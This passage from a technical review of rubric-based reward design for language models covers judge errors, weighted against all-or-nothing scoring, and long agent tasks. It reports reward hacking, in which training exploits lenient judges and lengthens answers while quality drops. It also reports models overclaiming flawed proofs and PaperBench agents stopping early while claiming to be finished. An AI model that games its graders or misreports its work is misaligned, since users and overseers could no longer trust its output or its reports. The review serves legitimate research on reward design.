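| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

A model can earn points on many medical criteria just by mentioning an item. Science criteria require actual steps, such as deriving a particular energy threshold, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 answers. The science model had to write real explanations, but it still earned more for adding relevant, unrequested material.

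It is less clear that training made the science answers worse. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused than the untrained model's, and judges disagreed on which mattered more. When two judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained science model in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna mostly chose the untrained one. In medicine, both judges chose the untrained model more often.

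In writing, both judges clearly preferred the model trained on the weighted sum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never chose the untrained model in 300 pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in four. The proposed mechanism does not explain this, because extra material also earned substantial reward in writing. The researchers suggested that writing models might work the new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. When they compared the two kinds of edit at similar lengths, the reward was about the same, and they left the question open.

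The rubrics also differ by subject. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while those for the other subjects average 27 to 32 positive ones. Four subjects are too few to separate the effect of the topic from that of the rubric's design.

Grouping hurts when the user wants a long list. On ResearchQA, which measures how thoroughly a response covers the research on a question, the 4B model scored 62.9 with the weighted sum and 61.1 with ProRubric. Grouping the original science criteria word for word recovered at most about three points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten dimensions.

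### How far the medical result can be trusted

Every score in the medical comparison comes from a judge model, and no physician read the trained models' answers. The researchers checked the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against existing physician labels for 29,511 response-criterion pairs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.62, and the average physician scored 0.65 against other physicians. On criteria for complex responses, the judge scored 0.45 and physicians 0.57. This wider gap is a reason for caution, because long answers are the issue here.

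DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's dimensions, which could have favoured responses that suited its own taste. The effect was probably small, since appropriateness was 38.1 with dimensions from Doubao-lite and 39.8 with those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same seed. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them gave a similar gain over the weighted sum.

The finding comes from one group's work with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, though it held in every medical run with both sizes. A larger model may give the key advice more reliably from the start, but the weighted sum would still reward it for extra material. An earlier paper, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reported a similar reversal and attributed it to rubrics that omit important faults.

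The medical result also makes some other gains harder to interpret. Shahriari, Som and Song (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that very different sets of verdicts can add up to the same reward. They borrow a method from exam scoring that treats each verdict as evidence about one underlying level of quality and estimates how difficult and how informative each criterion is. With Qwen3.5-4B, their reward raised the average criterion score on four sets of rubrics by 1.7 points over GRPO with the usual sum. But that score counts criteria met, as coverage does, and in the medical experiments coverage rose while the answers got worse. The assumption of one underlying level of quality also does not fit a response that lists every cause but misses the emergency.

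### Essential criteria first

A more direct remedy is to withhold all credit until the response meets the criteria that matter most. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) applies this rule to a Qwen3 model that answers questions about images. Each rubric criterion is either essential or additional and has a weight from 1 to 3. A judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for criteria that need interpretation, and a program scores the ones it can check, such as a number or a position in the image.

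The reward is the weighted sum, but it drops to zero in either of these cases:

- At least one essential criterion scores below 0.5.
- At least two essential criteria score between 0.5 and 1.

A response therefore keeps the rest of its reward if it falls slightly short on one essential criterion, but loses all of it if it fails one outright. If the urgent advice in the fever example is the only essential criterion, the response that meets the other nine criteria earns 0 instead of 0.9, and the response that meets only the four criteria on urgent care still earns 0.4.

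Before applying the rule, Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores within the rollout group to magnify small differences. If every response scores above a set threshold but the scores differ, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. The stretching can make the rule harsher. A response that scores 0.9 on two essential criteria, and is the lowest in its group on both, would count as only partly meeting them and earn 0.

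They trained on three collections of image questions and tested on 15 benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, charts and documents. The comparison is with ordinary training on verifiable answers:

| Training questions | Verifiable answers | Rubrics with the essential-criteria rule |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The untrained model averaged 73.5. The rubric reward also included extra criteria, the stretched scores and a specially trained judge. No run removed only the essential-criteria rule, so that rule may account for little of the gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points. For each method, Yu and colleagues reported the saved version of the model with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks, which probably makes all the trained scores somewhat too high.

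Their rubrics were short, with about three criteria per question in the judge's training data. The rule would be riskier for a rubric with ten of its 30 criteria labelled essential, because one wrong verdict from the judge could remove the whole reward.

Mistakes can cancel credit in the same way. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which also trains models on images, gives weighted partial credit for positive criteria, but a confirmed pitfall cancels both that credit and the credit for a correct final answer. Avoiding a pitfall earns nothing, so a response with no content gets no points for avoiding mistakes.

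*ScopeIF* (2026) addresses a related problem in prompts with several precise instructions. It gives partial credit for coming close to following an instruction, which could let several near misses outscore full compliance with one instruction. Suppose a prompt has five instructions. One response follows three and scores 0.9 and 0.5 for closeness on the others, and another follows four and scores 0 on the last. A plain average gives them 0.88 and 0.80. *ScopeIF* instead averages the closeness scores, so that all the near misses together count as at most one instruction. The first response then earns (3 + 0.7) / 5 = 0.74, and the second still earns 0.80. All instructions have equal weight, so the rule would not protect an instruction that matters more than the others.

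### Rubrics that pay only for full marks

Under an all-or-nothing rubric, meeting one criterion can't make up for failing another, because a response must meet every criterion to earn anything. But full successes quickly become rarer as the list gets longer. If a model meets each criterion 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of eight criteria 43 per cent of the time but all of 30 only 4 per cent of the time. With eight rollouts per prompt, 71 per cent of groups would contain no full success on the longer rubric, compared with 1 per cent on the shorter one.

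Judge errors add to the loss, as faulty unit tests do for code. If the judge wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the criteria that a response meets, a response that meets all 30 criteria passes them all only 21 per cent of the time.

The single-dimension version of ProRubric is close to an all-or-nothing rubric, since the judge gives one verdict on the whole response. In 63 to 66 per cent of its rollout groups, every rollout got the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. This version still matched the full method on appropriateness and lost only 1.5 points of coverage. The remaining third of the groups were enough for most of the learning, perhaps because a single verdict on a whole response is more lenient than 30 separate ones.

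Other tasks lose more when the reward is all-or-nothing. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trains a model to rewrite search queries. When the reward was 1 if the search returned a relevant document near the top and 0 otherwise, only 6.5 per cent of groups contained any difference in reward. With a reward that blends several measures of search quality, 41.4 per cent did. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses the fraction of criteria met as the reward for similar reasons, on prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each.

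Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, worked out when the fraction of criteria a response meets is a better training signal than a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole response. They take full success as the goal, so partial credit for a wrong response is an error, which they call the relaxation gap. A response that meets four of five criteria has a gap of 0.8. Averaging several verdicts also helps, because the judge's random errors partly cancel out.

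On a wrong response, their theorem guarantees that the fraction gives the more accurate update if

$$(1 - q' + \alpha' \Delta)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$$

where *K* is the number of criteria, Δ is the relaxation gap and 1 − *q* is how often the single verdict wrongly accepts a failed response. The judge correctly rejects an unmet criterion with probability *q′*, and α′ is *q′* plus the probability that it correctly accepts a met one, minus 1. Suppose there are five criteria and the judge is right on each 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the response meets it. For a response that meets one criterion, the left side is 0.10, so the guarantee holds if the single verdict wrongly accepts such responses at least 10 per cent of the time. For a response that meets four, the figure is 64 per cent.

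Partial credit is therefore least reliable for nearly complete responses by this standard. The result assumes that the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, and the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the paper's experiments, training on the fraction of criteria met improved scores on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, by up to 11.1 points, but that gain doesn't show how an all-or-nothing rubric would have done in the same runs.

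*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes another way to train on failed responses. If a response follows only two of three instructions, the method can rewrite the prompt to ask for only those two. The response then fully satisfies the new prompt, so training can reward it without giving partial credit on the original.

Whether partial credit or an all-or-nothing reward works better also depends on what the model can already do. Shang and colleagues compared the two on IFBench, another test of following instructions, with partial credit giving 0.5 for each of two instructions. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could learn both faster with the all-or-nothing reward. When it followed both about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. But in some cases where one instruction was much easier, the model learned both quickly with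 partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward failed.

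## Judges that credit half-met criteria

A rubric can reward partial success even when each criterion is all or nothing. Suppose a criterion for the fever question reads "Tells the parent to call a doctor now and to give no medicine before the call". A response that only tells the parent to call meets half the criterion and should earn nothing. If the judge marks the criterion as met, the response earns its full weight.

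In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often such errors occur during training.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. For each subject, they ran the training twice and changed only the judge. The weak judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model that costs much more to run.

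A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the judges' verdicts but did not affect the reward. On the untrained model's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria and 75.8 per cent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1 per cent in both subjects. Every judge received the same instructions, which were to credit a criterion only if the response met all its parts.

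Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model on 300 prompts from outside the training set and calculated an exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but did not 25 updates earlier. Suppose the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight. If the panel unanimously rejects four and disagrees on two, the rate is 40 per cent, because disputed criteria count as valid.

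| Subject | Weak judge, first reading | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

Ordinary judge error explains much of the initial 39 per cent rate in medicine. Before training, the panel credited about 25 per cent of the rubric weight. The weak judge wrongly rejected 6.8 per cent of criteria and wrongly credited 10.3 per cent, so it credited roughly 28.5 per cent, and about a third of that credit was wrong. Training with the weak judge raised the rate from 39 to 65 per cent, while training with the strong judge did not raise it. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with the weak judge on the medical prompts, also started near 39 per cent and rose about 25 points, so using a larger model did not help.

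Because the rate is a share, it can rise when wrong credits become more common or when real improvements become rarer. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reward that the panel would have given rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by update 250, then fell to 0.36 by update 450. The training judge's reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only that reward would have seen no reason to stop training.

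Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They showed the model the rubric, had it write ten responses to each test prompt, and compared how probable those responses were for the model with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In the runs with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 updates of when the panel's reward peaked.

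### What the judges accepted

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence on why the judge had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types. The examples here are illustrations based on the fever question:

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Response that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion met | 36.0% | Says to call a doctor now and to give no medicine before the call | Says only to call a doctor now |
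| Implied content taken as stated | 34.6% | States that fever at six weeks can mean a serious infection | Says that young babies need prompt attention |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | States that 38 °C or more counts as a fever at this age | Explains how to take a baby's temperature |

Errors of the first type made up 32.9 per cent of all wrong credits. In most of them, the response met only one half of an "A and B" requirement. In the rest, it gave fewer items than the criterion required.

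The second type also includes many half-met criteria. In 16.6 per cent of all cases, the response made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification, such as why the parent should call a doctor. Together with the first type, these cases make up just over half of the wrong credits.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Explicitly telling the judges to require every part of a criterion did not prevent the errors. Grading each criterion in a separate request did not help much either, and changed the judges' agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

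Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. They measured agreement by averaging the F1 scores for passes and fails. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong judge scored 80.1 in one subject and 80.2 in the other. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By this measure, the strong judge agrees with the experts about as well as the panel models do, so experts might have allowed some of the credits that the panel called wrong.

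Such disagreements are likely when a criterion is only half met. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judge models agreed with 89 to 98 per cent of human experts' rejections but were stricter than the experts about what satisfied a criterion. The paper suggests that the models and the experts treated half-met criteria differently. A strict panel could therefore inflate the exploitation rate, but its strictness would not easily explain the rise under the weak judge, since the same panel found no rise under the strong one.

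### Splitting a criterion or joining two

One remedy for half-met criteria is to split them. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tell the model that writes their rubrics to break up most criteria that contain "and". In their example, one criterion asks a response to identify George Washington as the first US president and to mention that he served two terms. They split it into two criteria, each with a yes-or-no answer.

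The full method also splits criteria that too many sample responses meet and removes repetitive ones. With its rubrics, GPT-4o chose the better of two responses 73.3 per cent of the time on the JudgeBench benchmark, compared with 66.8 per cent when a model wrote the rubric in one pass after seeing sample responses. The comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting criteria.

Splitting a criterion into its parts changes the scoring rule as well as the judging. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) describes a test in which a criterion worth *P* points with *N* parts becomes *N* criteria worth *P*/*N* points each. Scores should rise for an "A and B" criterion, because a response that meets only one part now gets some of the points. They should fall for an "A or B" criterion, because such a response used to get all the points. Both predictions reverse for penalties.

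A third option is to judge each part separately and award the points only if every part passes. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) similarly splits a criterion into parts that are each necessary to meet it.

Suppose "A and B" is worth one point and the judge is right about any single requirement 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors. When the two are joined, it accepts 95 per cent of responses that meet both, 30 per cent of those that meet only A and 5 per cent of those that meet neither. The expected payments are:

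| Response | Joined | Split, half a point each | Judged separately, paid together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Meets only A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.048 |
| Meets both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.903 |
| Gain from adding B to A | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.855 |

The joined criterion gives less reward for A alone than the split pair does, and more for adding B, as long as the judge accepts fewer than half of the responses that meet only A. If it accepts 80 per cent of them, adding B raises the average reward by only 0.15, and the split pair gives the better incentive. Training can push this acceptance rate above half even if the judge doesn't change, because it reinforces the half-complete responses that the judge accepts. Joined criteria therefore work better with a strong judge than with a weak one.

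Judging the parts separately and rewarding them together gives the largest incentive to add B, but it gives almost no reward for A alone. If the model hardly ever manages B, most rollouts get a reward close to zero, which leaves little signal for training. The split pair gives a signal in that case. As with an all-or-nothing rubric, the judge is also more likely to wrongly reject at least one part as the number of parts grows.

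A judge can also award half marks. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, compared a three-grade scale that included partial credit with a choice of met or unmet. Agreement between judge models and human graders was about 20 points higher with two grades. Part of the difference is expected, since a third grade gives graders another way to disagree.

Shen and colleagues warn that repeatedly splitting criteria can produce new ones that track accidental features of the sample responses. Splitting may also make judges more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model broke rubrics into single requirements and rewrote the ones on which judges disagreed. The judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with humans did not improve.

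Whether to split a criterion also depends on how useful half an answer is. Each fact about Washington is useful without the other, so crediting them separately does little harm. Giving a medicine's dose without the daily maximum may be worse than giving no dose, so those two requirements belong in one criterion.

### A strong judge did not prevent worse answers

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse response. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the untrained model with the final medical model from the strong-judge run on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it judged without them.

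The two methods often reversed each other on the same prompt. On 432 prompts, both had a winner by majority vote, and on 304 of those the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
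| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The instructions for judging without a rubric may have exaggerated the loss, because they told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. But all three judges found more factual errors in the trained model's responses, which a preference for short answers would not explain.

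A stronger judge reduced the damage. According to GPT-5.4's ratings, the overall score in medicine fell 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science it fell 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so they could not measure how much these figures vary between runs.

### Incomplete rubrics or additive scoring

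Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6 per cent went to criteria that reward it for being correct or for avoiding something. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational and suggest testing their explanation by adding specific penalties.

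*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss of appropriateness to the weighted sum, because putting the same criteria in conjunctive groups recovered a third of the loss. But the judge in that experiment also gave one verdict on each group instead of one on each criterion, so the gain could come partly from different judging.

Judge error may also have contributed to the original loss. ProRubric compared the verdicts of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with those of Doubao-lite, a model related to the training judge.

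For 27.5 per cent of the physician criteria, Doubao-lite accepted the untrained model's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a judge from another family, rejected it. Training on the weighted sum raised this share to 44 to 46 per cent.

Each explanation is also incomplete. A complete rubric would not be enough, because under a weighted sum a response can make up for a listed fault by meeting other criteria. Conjunctive groups cannot penalise a false claim that no criterion mentions. ProRubric's failure clauses list such faults, so the method corrects both the rubric's content and the scoring.

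The ProRubric paper comes closest to testing both explanations. It tried adding one criterion, on answering the question and staying in scope. The criterion raised appropriateness by 8.2 points under the weighted sum, ProRubric alone raised it by 10.8, and the two together raised it by 17.1. Each change helped with or without the other, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

The extra criterion is a poor substitute for a complete rubric, though, because it responds mainly to answer length. The training judge marked it unmet on 54.0 per cent of the untrained model's answers. The share rose to 81.7 per cent when the researchers added rubric terms to the answers, but only to 57.1 per cent when they deleted the key sentence.

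A cleaner experiment would train models on the same prompts, each with one of four rewards. Two rewards would use the original rubric, and two would use a fuller one that lists specific faults, such as false claims and irrelevant advice. For each rubric, one reward would add up the criteria, and the other would credit a group of criteria only if the answer satisfied all of them. In all four, a strong judge would give a separate verdict on every criterion and software would combine the verdicts, so the two rewards for each rubric would differ only in arithmetic. Physicians would then compare the answers without seeing a rubric.

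If quality drops mainly because the original rubric omits some faults, the fuller rubric should restore most of the lost quality even under a weighted sum, and grouping the original criteria should do little. If additive scoring is the main cause, grouping the original criteria should restore most of the lost quality, and the fuller rubric should help much less if it is still scored as a weighted sum.

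## Leaving the hard part of a long task undone

A response may need only one more sentence to meet the second half of a rubric criterion, but an agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools) may need several hours to do the hard part of a long task. Most of the examples so far ignored the effort an attempt takes. If effort counts against the model, it can do better by finishing the easy parts and stopping.

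### When the hard part costs more than it earns

Suppose a task has three parts, each worth a third of the reward. Two easy parts take 5 units of effort each and succeed 90 per cent of the time. The hard part takes 20 units and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Each unit of effort lowers the reward by 0.006, and the parts succeed or fail independently. If the reward adds up the parts, the model earns:

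| Part | Expected reward | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each easy part | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Hard part | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

The model does best to complete the two easy parts and skip the hard one, which earns 0.54 on average instead of 0.52.

Under an all-or-nothing reward, a model that leaves out any part receives no reward. If it attempts all three parts, it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243. Subtracting 0.18 for the attempts leaves an expected gain of 0.063.

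The comparison changes if the model succeeds at the hard part only 5 per cent of the time. The all-or-nothing reward is then worth 0.04 on average, less than the same penalty of 0.18, so the model does best to try nothing. The summed reward still makes the easy parts worth doing, which helps a user who can use two of the three parts but not one who needs all three.

Under an all-or-nothing reward, an agent that can tell when a part has failed should start with the hard part, because it can stop after a failure and save the remaining effort. This raises its average gain from 0.063 to about 0.106. If the reward is instead the sum of the rewards for each part, the order makes no difference.

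In the example, attempting the hard part adds 0.1 to the sum, so a model has no reason to skip it unless effort has some downside. In practice, a limit on time or steps can create that downside. With a limit of 25 units, the model can't do all three parts, and it gets a higher sum from the two easy ones (0.6) than from one easy part and the hard one (0.4).

Developers also penalize effort directly. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents to recover when tools fail, lowers the reward for a completed task by 0.02 for each step after the twelfth, down to a minimum of 0.3. An unfinished task earns 0.3 times the share of required actions that the agent performed. Repeating the same call too often reduces the reward in both cases. A finished task therefore earns at least as much as an unfinished one with the same amount of repetition, and a failed attempt at the hard part earns no less for being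 long. Without the partial credit, every rollout received the same reward in 38 per cent of the training tasks.

In GRPO, a small length penalty on failed attempts can cancel the protection that an all-or-nothing reward gives to difficult attempts. Suppose every rollout in a group of four completes the easy parts, and only one also attempts the hard part. If the attempt fails, it has the lowest reward in the group because it is the longest, and its advantage is −1.73. If it succeeds, its advantage is 1.73. These values are the same under the sum and the all-or-nothing reward, so at a success rate of 30 per cent the average advantage of the attempt is −0.69 under both. Without the penalty, a failed attempt would tie with the other three and have an advantage of 0.

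### Subtasks, checkpoints and prerequisites

Organizers of programming contests faced this choice before developers of language models did. Xiaomi modelled MiMo's reward on the International Olympiad in Informatics, where a program usually earns a subtask's points only if it passes every test in that subtask. The score for a problem is the sum of the points across its subtasks. A problem might give 20 points for lists of up to 20 items, 30 for lists of up to 2,000 and 50 for the longest lists. A brute-force program earns the first 20 points, and a contestant with little time left may sensibly stop there.

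Scoring within a subtask is all or nothing, so what a model can skip without being worse off depends on how the designer divides the task. In the example with three parts, the designer could join the hard part to one easy part and give the pair two-thirds of the reward. The model then succeeds at the pair 27 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.18. Subtracting 0.15 for the attempt leaves a net gain of 0.03, so the pair is now worth attempting.

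*TheAgentCompany* (2024) uses a bonus instead. This benchmark puts agents to work in a simulated software company, where each of 175 tasks has checkpoints worth points. The score for a task is

$$S = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{total points}} + 0.5 \times S_{\text{full}}$$

where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns three points out of four scores 0.375. *TheAgentCompany* explains that the second half is there to stress the importance of reaching the end goal.

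The table applies four scoring rules to the example, assuming that the agent settles on a plan before it starts:

| Scoring rule | Hard part is worth trying above a success rate of | Still worth doing below that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the parts | 36% | Both easy parts |
| Hard part joined to one easy part | 25% | The other easy part |
| All or nothing | 22% | Nothing |
| Half for the sum, half for full completion | 21% | Both easy parts |

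The half-and-half rule works best in this example, where a failed attempt at the hard part doesn't lose the points for the easy parts. It encourages the hard part about as much as an all-or-nothing reward does, and it keeps the easy parts worthwhile. It worked less well in the bag exercise, where a failed attempt at the full algorithm also lost the easy points, so more than five-eighths of the reward had to depend on full success.

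Putting extra weight on the hard part makes it worth attempting only if the model succeeds often enough. At a success rate of 30 per cent, the hard part needs more than 40 per cent of the total weight for its expected reward to exceed the 0.12 penalty for attempting it. At 5 per cent, even the full weight would be too little.

Parts of a real task often depend on one another. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, records which checks are prerequisites of others. If a prerequisite fails, every check that depends on it fails too, and the partial score is the share of checks that still pass. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) uses a stricter rule in training. It splits a hard problem into a sequence of smaller ones and gives credit only for the correct answers before the first mistake. A rollout that solves the first, second and fourth of four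 subproblems earns credit for two. The paper's reason is that crediting each answer separately could let a model earn credit for late steps after failing earlier ones.

This rule encourages the model to attempt a hard part only if that part comes early. If the hard part in the example comes first, the easy parts earn nothing without it, and the full attempt is worth 0.27 against a penalty of 0.18. If it comes last, the model can complete both easy parts and stop. The hard part is then worth only 0.08, even less than under the plain sum, because it earns credit only when both easy parts succeed.

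*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gives credit for reaching the intermediate points of a reference solution. This could lower the reward of a model that reaches the answer without passing through all of them, so the method counts every earlier point as reached once the model reaches a later one, and all points as reached once it has the answer. The optimal policies are then the same as under a reward for the final answer alone. This result does not show what earns a model the most reward while it still fails the hard part most of the time.

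Credit for checkpoints is also only as reliable as the method used to verify them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), a program that fails gets a large penalty, which shrinks slightly for each stage the program reached, such as loading the data or training the model. The verifier recognises each stage by a message that the program prints. According to the paper, a separate copy of the model must insert these messages, because an agent in training could otherwise learn to print them without doing the work.

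### Proofs with half marks

A mathematical proof is harder to divide, because a missing step can make the rest worthless. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a DeepSeek model to write proofs and to grade them on three levels. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap scores 0.

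A model that proves the easy case of a theorem and leaves out the difficult one should therefore score 0, though a contest marker might give it some points. On China's 2024 national olympiad, the model solved four of the six problems and earned partial credit on another, for a total of 73.8 per cent. Human markers gave the unfinished proof about 43 per cent of the marks for that problem. In training, it could have earned only 0 or 0.5.

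Shao and colleagues noticed that when a model had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore added a reward for accurate self-assessment. If the response has the right format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the score the model gives itself, and *m* is a second check on whether the flaws it describes are real. With *m* equal to 1, the rewards are:

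| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A failed proof still earns 0.24 if the model admits the failure. This rewards honest reports, but it also rewards giving up. Suppose a model's proofs are either right, with probability *q*, or worthless. If the model judges its own work accurately, trying earns it 0.24 + 0.76*q* on average, which is always more than the 0.24 for submitting a poor proof and admitting it. If it always claims success, trying earns it only *q* on average, so it would do better to submit a poor proof and admit it unless it is right more than 24 per cent of the time.

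The model seems to have learned to assess itself rather than to give up. On problems it did not fully solve, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs. It also solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using far more computation than a single attempt. Shao and colleagues do not report a run without the self-assessment reward, so the reward's effect on how hard the model tries is unknown.

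### High partial scores and few finished tasks

An agent's partial score and completion rate can differ widely on long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, has 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by collecting receipts from email, checking them against bank records and reacting to a message that arrives midway. Each task has 27.25 checkpoints on average, which the evaluator applies to the final state of the computer.

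The binary score is the percentage of tasks with a full score, and the partial score is the average over all tasks. These are the results with a limit of 500 steps. The last column follows from the other two:

| Model | Binary score | Partial score | Average score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | 42 |
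| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6 | 22.1 | 18 |

A developer who chose between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 by partial score would pick GPT-5.5, which scores slightly higher but finishes fewer tasks.

Unless an agent is very reliable, it will almost inevitably finish few tasks that have many checkpoints. With 27 independent checkpoints, an agent that passed each one 95 per cent of the time would finish only a quarter of its tasks. But such an agent would have a partial score of 95, not 55, so real failures must cluster on particular tasks. Failures are also more common on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24 per cent of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison finished any task that takes more than 163 minutes.

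*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that extra computation mostly adds partial credit rather than finished tasks, but its figures don't clearly support this. Claude Opus 4.8 used about six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5, and its partial score was 5.3 points higher and its binary score 7.6 points higher. Since these are different models, the gap may also have little to do with the amount of computation.

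*TheAgentCompany* has a smaller gap, partly because its formula halves the credit for unfinished tasks. The best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3 per cent of the tasks and scored 39.3. Unfinished tasks contributed 9 points to that score, so the agent earned on average about a quarter of the available credit on them before halving.

None of these gaps shows that the agents chose to skip the hard parts. On *OSWorld 2.0*, they mostly lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, or failed to check their work. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort recovering from mistakes and fixing them.

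### Agents that stop early

Other benchmarks did record agents giving up. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. Each paper has a rubric arranged as a tree. A judge model marks the lowest items as met or unmet, and each higher item's score is the weighted average of the items directly below it. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these lowest items in total. The weights reflect an item's importance to the paper, not its difficulty.

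Some items give credit for writing the right code, some for code that runs, and some for reproducing the paper's result. The result items alone would be enough to grade a perfect reproduction, and Starace and colleagues added the other two kinds to give partial credit. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4 per cent on a version of the benchmark that counts only the code items, compared with 24.4 per cent on the full benchmark with the same set-up.

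The agents had up to 12 hours, but every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming either that it had finished or that it had met a problem it could not solve. Starace and colleagues then removed the option to stop and changed the prompts to encourage work in small steps:

| Model | Could stop early | Could not stop early |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
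| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |

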